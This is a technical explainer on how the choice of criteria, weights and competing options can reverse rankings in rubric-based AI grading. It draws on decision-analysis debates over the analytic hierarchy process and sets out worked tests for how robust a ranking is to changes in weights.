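# Rank reversal and criterion weighting sensitivity in rubric-guided AI judges

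## What is a rubric-guided judge, and what counts as a rank reversal?

A rubric-guided judge is a language model that grades a text, usually another model's response to a prompt, against a written list of requirements called a rubric. Each requirement is a criterion, such as "states the correct dose". The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, in the simplest case met or not met. Each criterion also has a weight, a number of points reflecting its importance, and a response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. Developers use these judges where no program can check an answer, as with medical advice or legal analysis. They use the scores to rank and train models.

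Someone has to choose a rubric's criteria and points, and a different choice can reverse the order of two unchanged responses. Specialists in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the branch of operations research that studies choices among options with several criteria, call this rank reversal. They were debating it decades before people began grading chatbots.

### From verdicts to a score

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall rating, from analytic rubrics, which produce a verdict for each criterion. Only analytic rubrics allow a ranking to be recomputed under different weights, because a holistic rating has no separate verdicts to reweight. The paper's software makes one model call per criterion, because when a judge grades all the criteria at once, a good impression on one tends to influence its verdict on the next. In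 the work on training, verdicts are most often yes-or-no, but they can also be graded levels, such as a helpfulness scale, or unordered categories, with a number between 0 and 1 assigned to each option.

Write w for a criterion's weight and v for the verdict on it, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. With n criteria, all with positive weights, the score is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

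The numerator is the weighted sum and the denominator is the number of points available. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They say the division makes scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. It doesn't change the order of two responses to the same prompt, because both totals are divided by the same number.

A weighted sum affects the order of responses because it lets criteria compensate for one another. Enough small merits can outweigh one large failure. For an example in which they nearly do, suppose a rubric has five criteria worth 11 points in all, and a judge has graded three responses to one question.

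| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | met | not met | met |
| Source | 2 | not met | met | met |
| Caveat | 2 | not met | met | not met |
| Structure | 1 | met | not met | met |
| Tone | 1 | not met | met | not met |
| **Points earned** | 11 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| **Score** | | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| **Criteria met** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Answer A is correct and well organised but has no source or caveat. Answer B is wrong but polite, and has both a source and a caveat. A scores one point higher than B. Answer C meets every criterion that A meets and also gives a source, so C dominates A, meaning that it does at least as well on every criterion and better on one.

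### HealthBench and its penalties

Real rubrics are longer, and many subtract points. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. They work for the company whose medical assistant they were testing, so their paper is more reliable on how the scoring works than on how good the assistant is.

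*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a rubric for responses to a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for directly explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for advising the user to text less and call more. It loses 5 points for not telling the user to seek professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness worsen or if numbness develops.

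A "met" verdict on a criterion with negative points therefore lowers the score, and the grading prompt has to make that clear to the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to report whether the described behaviour occurs, not whether the response is good. If a criterion has several parts, the response must satisfy all of them, but it need not cover every item in a list that follows "such as" or "including". Rubrics for the HealthBench tasks used in the paper's cost estimates averaged 11.6 criteria, so a judge that grades one criterion per call needs about a dozen calls per response.

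A response's HealthBench score is the sum of the points, positive and negative, for every criterion it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric. A perfect response scores 1, and the score can be negative.

One case in Ravichandran and colleagues scores below zero. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after factor replacement and that blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and 8 for a specific dose of factor replacement. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids, discussed factor replacement without giving a dose, and never told the clinician to call for help. Its response scores 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12.

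Users of HealthBench treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues clip every response's score to the range from 0 to 1, so this one becomes 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores for single conversations, then averages over conversations, weighting each equally regardless of how many criteria it has. *OPD Before RL* also allows negative scores. The choice affects rankings. A response that didn't mention help, fluids or a dose would score −10 out of 25, or −0.4, which is worse than this one's −0.12, but clipping would tie them at 0.

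Another way to avoid negative numbers is to rewrite each penalty as a criterion of avoidance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for HealthBench: a response that would have lost 10 points for some behaviour now earns 10 points for its absence. Let P be the sum of the positive points, N the sum of the penalties without their minus signs, and S the original score. A response that triggers a penalty used to lose its points and now gets nothing. A response that avoids the penalty used to get nothing and now gains the points. Either way the total rises by the size of the penalty, so over the whole rubric every response gains N, and the points available grow from P to P + N:

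new score = (P × S + N) / (P + N)

In the haemophilia case, P is 25 and N is 10, so the score moves from −0.12 to 7/35, or 0.2. The same shift and rescaling apply to every response to that prompt, so their order doesn't change, but the gaps between their scores shrink to P / (P + N) of their previous size. Gunjal and colleagues achieve the same effect through wording. They phrase their "pitfall" criteria positively from the start ("The response avoids misinformation") and give each a weight of 0.9, against 1.0 for an essential criterion.

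That guarantee holds only within one prompt. The shrinking factor varies with the share of penalties in each rubric, so averaging over many prompts can change the order of the models. For example, two conversations might each have 10 positive points, with 10 points of penalties in the first and none in the second. Model X scores 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second, an average of 0.60, while Model Y scores 0.2 and 0.9, an average of 0.55. After the rewriting, X scores 0.9 and 0.4 while Y scores 0.6 and 0.9, so Y leads by 0.75 to 0.65. In the one comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues print, eleven versions of a model from successive stages of training ranked in the same order under both scorings, though the scores themselves changed a good deal. The untrained model scored 0.212 under one and 0.474 under the other, on the same responses.

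### How the scores become a training signal

Developers train on rubric scores in two main ways. One is to build preference pairs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a judge grades two responses from 0 to 100 on each item of a checklist. The response with the higher weighted average is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimization then trains the model on these pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The label records only which response scored higher, but the size of the gap can still affect which pairs enter the training set. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, selects the top four qualifying pairs by score margin for each instruction. Under the written points, A would be chosen over B, and a reversal would swap the labels.

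The other way is reinforcement learning with the score as the reward, most often through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The model samples several responses to one prompt, called the rollout group. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses, and Plesner and colleagues sample 8. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the effect of a response's score depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Rewriting penalties as avoidance has no effect on GRPO within a group, because the subtraction removes the shift in scores and the division removes the rescaling. Clipping scores at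 zero does affect GRPO, because it erases differences that the algorithm would have used.

### What has to change for a reversal

Suppose someone records the verdicts on A and B once and never touches them again. The order of the two can still flip.

The simplest cause is a change of weights. If each of the five criteria is worth one point, B beats A by three criteria to two, and C, which led B by three points, now ties with B. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes equal weights as the common practice in rubric-based evaluation. It gives a case much like that of A and B, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Unequal weights from an expert don't necessarily settle the matter. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026)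 reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more points on the less essential criteria. Five expert personas simulated by a language model decided which criteria were essential, so the finding is better evidence that written weights are open to dispute than that those ten rubrics are wrong.

The list of criteria can change while the existing weights stay the same. Suppose we add a sixth criterion, "names a next step", worth 2 points, and B meets it but A does not. B now leads 7 to 6. Deleting a criterion is arithmetically the same as setting its weight to zero, so it could be treated as a change of weights. Adding one is different because it requires new verdicts from the judge, which reweighting the old verdicts cannot replace.

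A change of competitors can reverse the order of two responses only if the scoring rule takes the whole group into account. With fixed points and a separate verdict on each response, adding C cannot affect A and B, which score 6 and 5 whichever other responses are present. The plain weighted sum therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in decision theory that the order of two options not depend on which other options are present. Suppose instead that the responses that meet a criterion split its points equally. With only A and B present, no criterion is met by both, so A still leads by 6 to 5. When C is added, A has to share the 5 points for correctness and the 1 for structure, and drops to 3. B shares only the 2 points for the source and drops to 4. B now leads A, with the same verdicts and weights, because C has more in common with A than with B.

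GRPO also uses the whole group, but it subtracts the same average from every reward and divides the results by the same number, so it cannot put B above A. But adding C can reverse the direction of the training signal for A. When the group contains only A and B, the average is 5.5 points and A is above it. Adding C raises the average to 6.33, which puts A below it, so training now pushes against A even though A still outranks B.

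All of this assumes fixed verdicts, but a judge's verdicts can vary. If the judge grades A again with the same rubric and weights, it may find correctness not met, which drops A to 1 point and puts B ahead. This is a measurement error or inconsistency, which is a separate problem from rank reversal. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as HealthBench graders and measured how consistent each was when it graded the same material repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.8% and Grok 4.20 scored 66.7%. Verdicts can also differ between judges. When three leading models each graded 454 criteria three times and took their own majority verdict, all three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade three AI research assistants. Both judges produced the same ranking, but the gap between first and second place was statistically significant under one (p = 0.003) and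 not the other (p = 0.219).

Inconsistent grading and changes in criterion weights can both reverse a ranking, but they need different remedies. Repeated grading and majority votes can steady a verdict. Even a perfectly consistent judge, though, would still rank A first under the written points and B first under equal points. To isolate the effect of the weights, an experimenter has to store the verdict on every criterion and recompute the totals from those verdicts. If the judge graded again under the new weights, its verdicts might change too, and nobody could tell which change had moved the ranking.

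## What did decision analysis find out about rank reversal?

One of the most widely used methods in MCDA divides a criterion's points among the options, in much the same way as the rule that put response B ahead of response A when response C was added. Specialists have argued about the consequences since 1983.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s for decisions in which some criteria have no natural unit. He describes three principles: decomposition, comparison and synthesis. The user breaks the problem into levels, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom. Then the user compares the options two at a time on each criterion, rating how many times better one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The reverse comparison is the reciprocal. Liu and Zhang (2020), in *A modified axiomatic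 foundation of the analytic hierarchy process*, quote Saaty's illustration: if one stone is five times heavier than another, the second must be a fifth as heavy. Comparing the criteria in the same way gives their weights.

The answers on one criterion fill a square table, the pairwise comparison matrix, from which the method calculates a number for each option, called its priority. The priorities are easy to find if the answers are perfectly consistent. If B is nine times as good as A, and A is equal to C, then B should be nine times as good as C, and the priorities of A, B and C are in the ratio 1:9:1. Real answers are seldom this consistent, so Saaty takes the priorities from the matrix's principal eigenvector, a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The consistency ratio measures how inconsistent the answers are. By convention a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable,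 as Calvo and Mazurek (2026) explain in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*.

The last step is a weighted sum, as in a rubric, except that the method first divides each option's priority on a criterion by the total for all the options. An option's score on a criterion is then its share of that total, and the scores on each criterion sum to 1. Users of AHP call this the distributive mode.

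### An exact copy reverses the order

*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) contains the example that started the dispute. It has three equally weighted criteria and three options called A, B and C, which are unrelated to the responses graded earlier under the same letters. Belton and Gear obtained the scores from pairwise comparisons. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) assigns the same scores directly on a scale from 1 to 10 and gets the same result, so the result does not depend on using pairwise comparisons.

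| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Option B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Column total** | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| **Total with D, a copy of B** | 20 | 12 | 27 |

With three options, the method divides by 11, 11 and 18 and averages:

A = (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) / 3 = 0.45

B = (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) / 3 = 0.47

C gets 0.08, so B comes first. Now add option D, which has exactly the scores of B. The totals rise to 20, 12 and 27:

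A = (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) / 3 = 0.37

B = (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) / 3 = 0.29

D also gets 0.29, and A is now first by a wide margin. The weights and the scores of A and B have not changed.

The ranking reversed because adding D raised the column totals by different proportions. Before D arrived, B led A by 8/11 on criterion 1 and trailed by 8/11 on criterion 2. These differences cancelled, so B ranked ahead of A because of its 1/18 lead on criterion 3. D, a copy of B, adds 9 to the first column total, which cuts B's lead on criterion 1 to 8/20, or 0.40. It adds only 1 to the second, so A's lead on criterion 2 falls only to 8/12, or 0.67. B loses most on criterion 1, where it is strongest, because D also scores high there.

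Under equal weights, one raw point on any criterion adds one third divided by that column's total to an option's final score. Criteria 1 and 2 have the same total at first, so a point on either is worth the same. After the copy of B is added, a point on criterion 2 is worth 20/12, or about 1.67, times as much as a point on criterion 1. The weights are still one third each, but dividing by the column totals has changed how much a point on each criterion counts. Without that division, B would lead A by 19 raw points to 18, however many copies of B were present.

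Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected to the example, arguing that nobody would list an exact copy as a separate option. James Dyer replied with a near copy that scores 8, 1 and 8, as Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*. B dominates this new option, but A still overtakes B, by 0.37 to 0.30. Reversal can also happen without a near copy. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, start with two options that score 0.477 and 0.523. When they add a third that is much stronger than both on one criterion and somewhat stronger on another, the original two score 0.346 and 0.321.

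Peng and colleagues also object that B is 9/8 as good as A on criterion 3, a ratio that Saaty's scale doesn't allow. If the user rounds it to 1, A and B start level at 0.46, and adding the copy of B puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.28. They don't count this as a reversal, but the copy has still demoted B. When they fit the scores to the scale in two other ways, the full reversal remains. Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, uses simulations to argue that priorities are only estimates, and that evidence which treats them as exact should be set aside. That is a fair warning about a lead of 0.47 to 0.45, but Ishizaka and Siraj's direct scores contain no estimation error, and the order still reverses.

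### Is the reversal a flaw?

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP), calls the rankings from AHP arbitrary. Dyer blames the assumption that a user can set the weights of the criteria independently of the options below them in the hierarchy, and recommends combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, an older approach that gives each criterion its own fixed scale. According to Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Dyer reads many rank reversals in AHP as violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

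The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out four versions of that condition in 1957 and thought the strictest might be too strict. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite this in AHP's defence. But one of the four versions requires only that adding an option that an existing one equals or dominates never changes which of the old options is best. Belton and Gear's copy and Dyer's near copy are both additions of this kind, and the distributive mode fails even this requirement.

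Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, argued instead that rank reversal can be legitimate. Saaty and colleagues illustrate this with a story from the psychologists Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. A woman in a small town finds two hats in the only hat shop and slightly prefers the first. If the clerk then finds a copy of the first hat, she may buy the second to avoid meeting someone wearing the same one. Saaty and colleagues argue that an option can lose value as copies of it multiply, and that a method that rates options one at a time cannot account for this. *Rank Preservation and Reversal in Decision Making* (2015) adds that an old car looks worse next to a new car than next to another used car.

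The hat story shows that a sensible person's ranking can depend on what else is on sale, but it is a weaker defence of dividing by column totals. The shopper cares about being the only person in such a hat, and she could say how much. The distributive mode lowers the score of every copy whether or not anyone cares about uniqueness, by an amount that depends on the totals. In the car example, the change is in how good the car looks, and a buyer might reasonably want a method that corrects for this.

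*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* (1995) argues that reversal does not in itself invalidate the method, but that users must work out which situations the method suits. Ishizaka and Siraj summarise the practical guidance. Users should choose the distributive mode if nobody will add or remove options. If options may be added or removed, they should choose it only where the presence of those options ought to affect the ranking. The leading software packages offer both modes and leave the choice to the user. Liu and Zhang, reviewing the controversy after nearly four decades, found no widely accepted conclusion.

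Dyer's side seems to have the stronger argument when it comes to grading answers to a question. Whether one response states the correct dose does not depend on whether another does. The hat argument would apply if a developer wanted a varied set of responses and had a reason to mark down the fifth version of the same answer. Even then, stating a penalty for repetition would be clearer than letting one emerge from a division.

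### What the ideal mode repairs

Along with their example, Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Saaty's school first attacked this remedy and later adopted it as "ideal mode". With the scores in the table, A averages (1/9 + 1 + 8/9)/3 = 0.67 and B averages (1 + 1/9 + 1)/3 = 0.70. Adding a copy of B doesn't change the best score on any criterion, so both averages stay the same.

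The same reasoning applies to any added option that doesn't beat the existing best score on any criterion. The ideal mode therefore prevents reversals caused by adding exact copies, near copies like Dyer's, or any option that an existing one dominates. Removing an option also cannot cause a reversal, unless that option alone held the best score on some criterion.

Other reversals remain, such as one that Saaty and Vargas found in 1984 by adding an option that copied an existing one on two of three criteria and had the highest score on the third. The same happens in the table's example if we add an option E that matches B on criteria 2 and 3 but scores 12 on criterion 1. The method then divides the first column by 12 instead of 9, which lowers B's overall score far more than A's, so A leads B by 0.66 to 0.62. E would reverse them even with scores of 12, 1 and 1, which would put it behind both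 at 0.41.

Saaty and colleagues say that the ideal mode always preserves rank when users rate options one at a time. They also say rank can be preserved with pairwise comparisons by fixing the ideal using the first set of options and letting later ones score above 1. E would get 12/9, or 1.33, on criterion 1, while A and B would keep their 0.67 and 0.70. This works because new options no longer change the scale. But the outcome then depends on which options came first. If E had been in the first set, the same scores and weights would have put A ahead of B from the beginning.

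With yes-or-no verdicts, the ideal mode avoids rank reversal. If any response meets a criterion, the best score is 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. If no response meets it, every score is 0 and can stay 0. The ideal mode is therefore identical to the plain weighted sum. The distributive mode is the points-sharing rule under which adding the third response reversed the order of the first two.

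Another remedy is to multiply an option's scores instead of adding them. Dividing a column by any number then changes every option's product by the same factor, so the order of A and B stays the same (72 against 81 in the example). Ishizaka and Siraj point out that multiplication favours balance, sometimes absurdly. A bag with five apples and four pears scores 20 and a bag with fifteen apples and one pear scores only 15, although someone who values apples and pears equally would prefer the second bag, which holds seven more pieces of fruit. In a rubric with yes-or-no verdicts, a single unmet criterion would reduce the whole product to zero.

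### Other methods reverse too

Rank reversal also occurs in methods other than AHP. Mazurek and Calvo list reports of it in simple additive weighting, TOPSIS, and the outranking methods ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, and they cite a review of more than 130 publications on the subject. They conclude that reversal is a structural property of many methods and doesn't by itself prove a method faulty. In the methods that reverse, an option's score depends on the other options being compared.

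TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) ranks options by how close they are to a hypothetical option with the best score found on every criterion and how far they are from one with the worst. Before measuring these distances, the standard version divides each criterion's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. Adding an option increases this divisor. On Belton and Gear's scores with equal weights, B leads A by 0.56 to 0.54. With the copy of B added, A leads by 0.61 to 0.48.

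Outranking methods compare options in pairs and measure how strongly the criteria favour one over the other. PROMETHEE II adds up each option's results against all the rest. The Borda count, the simplest related procedure, gives an option one point on each criterion for every rival it beats there. If A beats B on three criteria out of five, A leads 3 to 2. Then a third option is added that is worse than B on all five criteria but better than A on the two where A loses to B. B gains five points from it and A only three, so B now leads 7 to 6, even though nobody would choose the third option.

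Pairwise comparisons can also produce reversals on a single criterion, where there are no criterion weights. Ishizaka and Siraj give a matrix for five options in which the user judges *b* twice as good as *a* and equal to *e*, but also judges *a* four times as good as *e*, which contradicts the first two judgments. The eigenvector method ranks *a* first, with 0.341 against 0.313 for *b*. Deleting *e* reverses the order, with *b* at 0.421 and *a* at 0.344. The original matrix had a consistency ratio of 0.07, well within the accepted limit, because the ratio averages over the whole matrix and can miss one serious contradiction. Calvo and Mazurek study a related instability, in which the order changes when every preference becomes stronger by the same rule.

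A weighted sum on fixed scales, as with the rubric responses earlier, is immune to a change of competitors but not to a change of weights. On the raw scores in the table, A is 8 points better than B on criterion 2, 8 points worse on criterion 1 and 1 point worse on criterion 3. A therefore wins whenever

w₂ > w₁ + w₃/8

With equal weights, the right-hand side is larger by an eighth, so B wins. Raising w₂ by more than 12.5% puts A in front. The reversal in the distributive mode follows from the same inequality. Dividing by the column totals is equivalent to weighting the raw scores by 1/11, 1/11 and 1/18 before the copy is added, and by 1/20, 1/12 and 1/27 afterwards. Only the second set of weights satisfies the inequality, so adding the copy moves A ahead of B.

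### A weight is an exchange rate

Dividing by a total or a maximum only changes the unit of a criterion's scores, which would be harmless if the weights changed to match. Wedley and Wijnmalen argue that people overlook this link between units and weights. In their own example, raising each criterion's weight in proportion to the growth of its column total restores the original two options to their former order and ratio. In Belton and Gear's example, the same correction changes the equal weights to about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and B is again ahead of A, by 0.32 to 0.31.

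In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one criterion makes up for a given loss on another. Suppose someone choosing between jobs would accept one more minute of commuting for an extra $100 a year. The jobs pay between $50,000 and $52,000, and the commutes range from 10 to 90 minutes. Going from the worst salary to the best is worth $2,000, and going from the worst commute to the best is worth 80 × $100, or $8,000. If each criterion is scored from 0 for the worst job to 1 for the best, this person's weights should be 20 for salary and 80 for commuting. These weights don't show whether the person thinks money matters less than time in general.

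Now a job paying $66,000 turns up. This widens the salary range from $2,000 to $16,000, so the salary weight should grow eightfold relative to the commuting weight. If the person rescales the salaries but keeps the old weights, each extra minute of commuting will have to be offset by $800 in salary, a rate nobody chose.

Decision analysts use a procedure called swing weighting to avoid such accidents. The person imagines an option that is at its worst on every criterion and chooses which criterion to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. The analyst never asks which criterion is more important, because that question has no definite answer until someone specifies the range from worst to best on each criterion.

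Much of the dispute over AHP is about what weights mean. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 book set out multiattribute utility theory, treat weights as scaling constants, which convert the criteria's scales to a common unit. Saaty and colleagues argue instead that weights should represent importance, and they accept that some criteria have acquired an importance of their own, apart from any particular option. That may be what people have in mind when they assign weights, but a weighted sum still uses them as rates of exchange between criteria.

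An experiment by Peng and colleagues shows how equal weights can express different preferences depending on which option the scale starts from. They tested a method that Belton and Gear had revised in 1985 so that criterion weights adjust whenever a new option changes the scale. Peng and colleagues applied the revised method twice to the same three options. When they started with A alone and equal weights, then added B and C, B beat A by 67 to 63. When they started with B alone and equal weights, A beat B by 28 to 18. They concluded that the method still suffers from rank reversal. But equal weights in the first run meant that the amounts A offers on each criterion are equally valuable, while in the second run they meant that the amounts B offers are equally valuable. B offers twice as much as A on the first criterion and a third as much on the last, so the two runs assumed different preferences,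 which explains the different rankings.

Yes-or-no criteria avoid part of the problem because their scale always runs from not met to met, and adding a new response can't change it. The weight is the number of points a response gets for meeting the criterion. In the rubric with 5 points for correctness and 2 for a source, being correct counts two and a half times as much as giving a source.

The wording of a criterion still determines how large an improvement its points reward. If an author tightens "gives a source" to "gives a peer-reviewed source for every claim" and leaves it at 2 points, those points now reward a much bigger improvement, so the rubric trades accuracy against sourcing at a different rate. Rescaling can also shrink the effect of a graded criterion. If a judge rates helpfulness from 1 to 5 and the software divides the rating by 5, the results run from 0.2 to 1, so a criterion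 nominally worth 10 points can separate two responses by at most 8. Subtracting 1 from the rating and dividing by 4 would restore the full 10.

An author can also check the points by reading them as exchange rates. In that rubric, the four criteria other than correctness add up to 6 points, so a wrong answer that meets all four outscores a correct answer that meets none, 6 to 5. An author who gave correctness the most points because it was "the most important" may never have considered that trade. If nothing in the rubric should make up for a wrong answer, correctness must be worth more than 6 points.

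## When does a preference survive a change of weights?

An author who reads a rubric's points as exchange rates can seldom defend the exact values. Few people could explain why correctness deserves 5 points, rather than 4 or 7, when a source deserves 2. They may still be sure of something looser, for instance that correctness matters most, or that none of the weights is wrong by more than a third. A pair of responses is stable for a stated range of weightings if it keeps its order under all of them. The stored verdicts are enough to find the stable pairs, so the judge doesn't have to regrade anything.

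Only the criteria that one response meets and the other doesn't can affect the order of the two. A criterion that both meet adds the same points to both totals, whatever its weight, and a criterion that neither meets adds nothing. Let P be the points that only the leader earns and N the points that only its rival earns. The three responses from the five-criterion rubric then compare as follows:

| Pair | Only the leader meets | P | Only the rival meets | N |
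|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | source | 2 | nothing | 0 |
| C over B | correctness, structure | 6 | caveat, tone | 3 |
| A over B | correctness, structure | 6 | source, caveat, tone | 5 |

A rubric with penalties fits this scheme once we rewrite each penalty as a criterion that gives points for avoiding the fault. Clipped scores don't fit it, because clipping can erase a difference between two responses.

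### Dominance

C beats A under all positive weights because it meets every criterion that A meets, plus the source criterion, whose weight is the difference between their totals. Only dominance gives this guarantee. If the rival meets even one criterion that the leader misses, a rubric author could make the rival win by putting nearly all the weight on that criterion.

*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves the same result for indices that combine several statistics about a country into one number. It allows weights of zero, so it guarantees only that the dominant option never scores lower. If a source had zero weight, C and A would tie.

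### Knowing only the order of importance

A team may agree that correctness matters at least as much as a source, a source at least as much as a caveat, and so on down the list, without agreeing on numerical weights. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, give the example of a hiring committee in this position. They use a test they credit to Kirkwood and Sarin (1985). The test is to go down the list from the most important criterion to the least, counting after each one how many criteria each response has met so far.

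| Criteria counted so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| and source | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| and caveat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| and structure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| and tone | 2 | 3 | 3 |

C's count is never below B's, so C never scores below B under any weights that respect the order. To see why, let L₁ to L₅ be C's lead in the count after each criterion. The difference between the two scores is

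C − B = (w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + (w₃ − w₄)L₃ + (w₄ − w₅)L₄ + w₅L₅

Each difference in brackets is zero or more, because the weights never increase down the list. So if none of the leads is negative, the sum can't be negative. Here the leads are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the sum reduces to w₁ − w₃ + w₄ − w₅. With the written points, that is 5 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 3, C's actual margin.

We can also see this without algebra by pairing each criterion that only B meets with a more important one that only C meets. Correctness outweighs the caveat, and structure outweighs tone.

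A fails the test against B because it meets only one of the first three criteria, while B meets two. Baucells and colleagues prove that whenever the test fails, some permitted weighting reverses the order. One such weighting gives equal weight to the criteria counted up to the point of failure and none to the rest. Here those criteria are correctness, source and caveat, and weighting them equally makes B beat A by two to one. The order of importance therefore doesn't determine which response ranks higher. The simplest such pair has three criteria, with one response meeting only the most important and the other meeting only the remaining two.

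C is guaranteed only to score at least as high as B, and with five equal weights they tie at three criteria each. The guarantee also depends on the order of the criteria, which the written points don't fully determine because structure and tone are worth 1 point each. The table lists structure first. If tone could matter more than structure, the last two rows would swap, B would lead C by 3 to 2 after four criteria, and the test would fail. An author who means the two to be equal can require their weights to stay equal. The count then needs checking only after both of them, where it is 3 to 3, so C passes again.

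When there are many criteria, knowing the order of the weights settles far more pairs than dominance does. In the simplest model that Baucells and colleagues use, verdicts are independent. If each verdict is also a coin toss, one of two responses at least equals the other on every criterion 44% of the time with five criteria and 6% of the time with twelve. The running counts settle the pair 87% of the time with five criteria and 62% of the time with twelve. Real verdicts are not coin tosses, and Baucells and colleagues find that both kinds of dominance become more common when the verdicts on a response rise and fall together. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek examined 51 real datasets and found that both kinds were prevalent.

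### A limit on the error in every weight

Another team may trust its points roughly, without being certain of their order. Let every weight be too high or too low by up to some factor f, each independently of the others. The worst case for the leader is that all of its own points are too high and all of its rival's are too low. Correcting them would leave the leader with P/f and the rival with N × f. The leader stays ahead as long as P/f is greater than N × f, which means

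f < √(P/N)

For C over B, the limit is √(6/3), or about 1.41, so the order holds even if every weight is wrong by a quarter. For A over B, it is √(6/5), or about 1.10. B moves ahead, 5.5 to 5.4, if correctness falls to 4.5 and structure to 0.9 while source and caveat each rise to 2.2 and tone rises to 1.1. Nobody assigns points precisely enough to rule out changes that small. In a rubric with whole-number points, rounding alone can introduce a larger error, since a criterion that deserves 1.4 points gets 1.

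Whether the order survives a change of weights depends on the ratio of P to N, which can't be determined from the gap between two scores alone. In a 100-point rubric, a 10-point lead may come from 10 unshared points against none, 20 against 10, or 55 against 45. The order survives any error in the weights in the first case, errors up to a factor of 1.41 in the second, and up to 1.11 in the third.

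A pair can pass this test comfortably and still fail the running counts. If only the leader earns 50 points for correctness and only its rival earns two minor criteria worth 2 points each, the leader stays ahead when the weights are off by up to a factor of about 3.5. It fails the running counts because equal weights also respect the criteria's order of importance, and they would put the rival ahead by two criteria to one.

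The worst-case calculation also works with separate limits for each weight. In 2018 Seth and McGillivray applied this idea to national indices, assuming that people agree only on a minimum and a maximum for each weight. Suppose the weight on correctness could be off by a point in either direction, and every other weight by half a point. In the worst case for C, it would have 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 points that B lacks, and B would have 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 points that C lacks, so C would stay ahead. In the worst case for A, it would have 4.5 points that B lacks, and B would have 6.5 points that A lacks, so B would be ahead.

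### Changing one weight at a time

The weakest guarantee, and the easiest to compute, covers a change to one weight while the others stay fixed. A leads B by one point, so the two tie when the weight on correctness falls from 5 to 4. In general, the leader stays ahead until the weight on a criterion that only it meets falls by the margin, or the weight on a criterion that only the rival meets rises by the margin.

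| Criterion | Written points | A stays above B while it is worth | C stays above B while it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | more than 4 | more than 2 |
| Source | 2 | less than 3 | any amount |
| Caveat | 2 | less than 3 | less than 5 |
| Structure | 1 | more than 0 | any amount |
| Tone | 1 | less than 2 | less than 4 |

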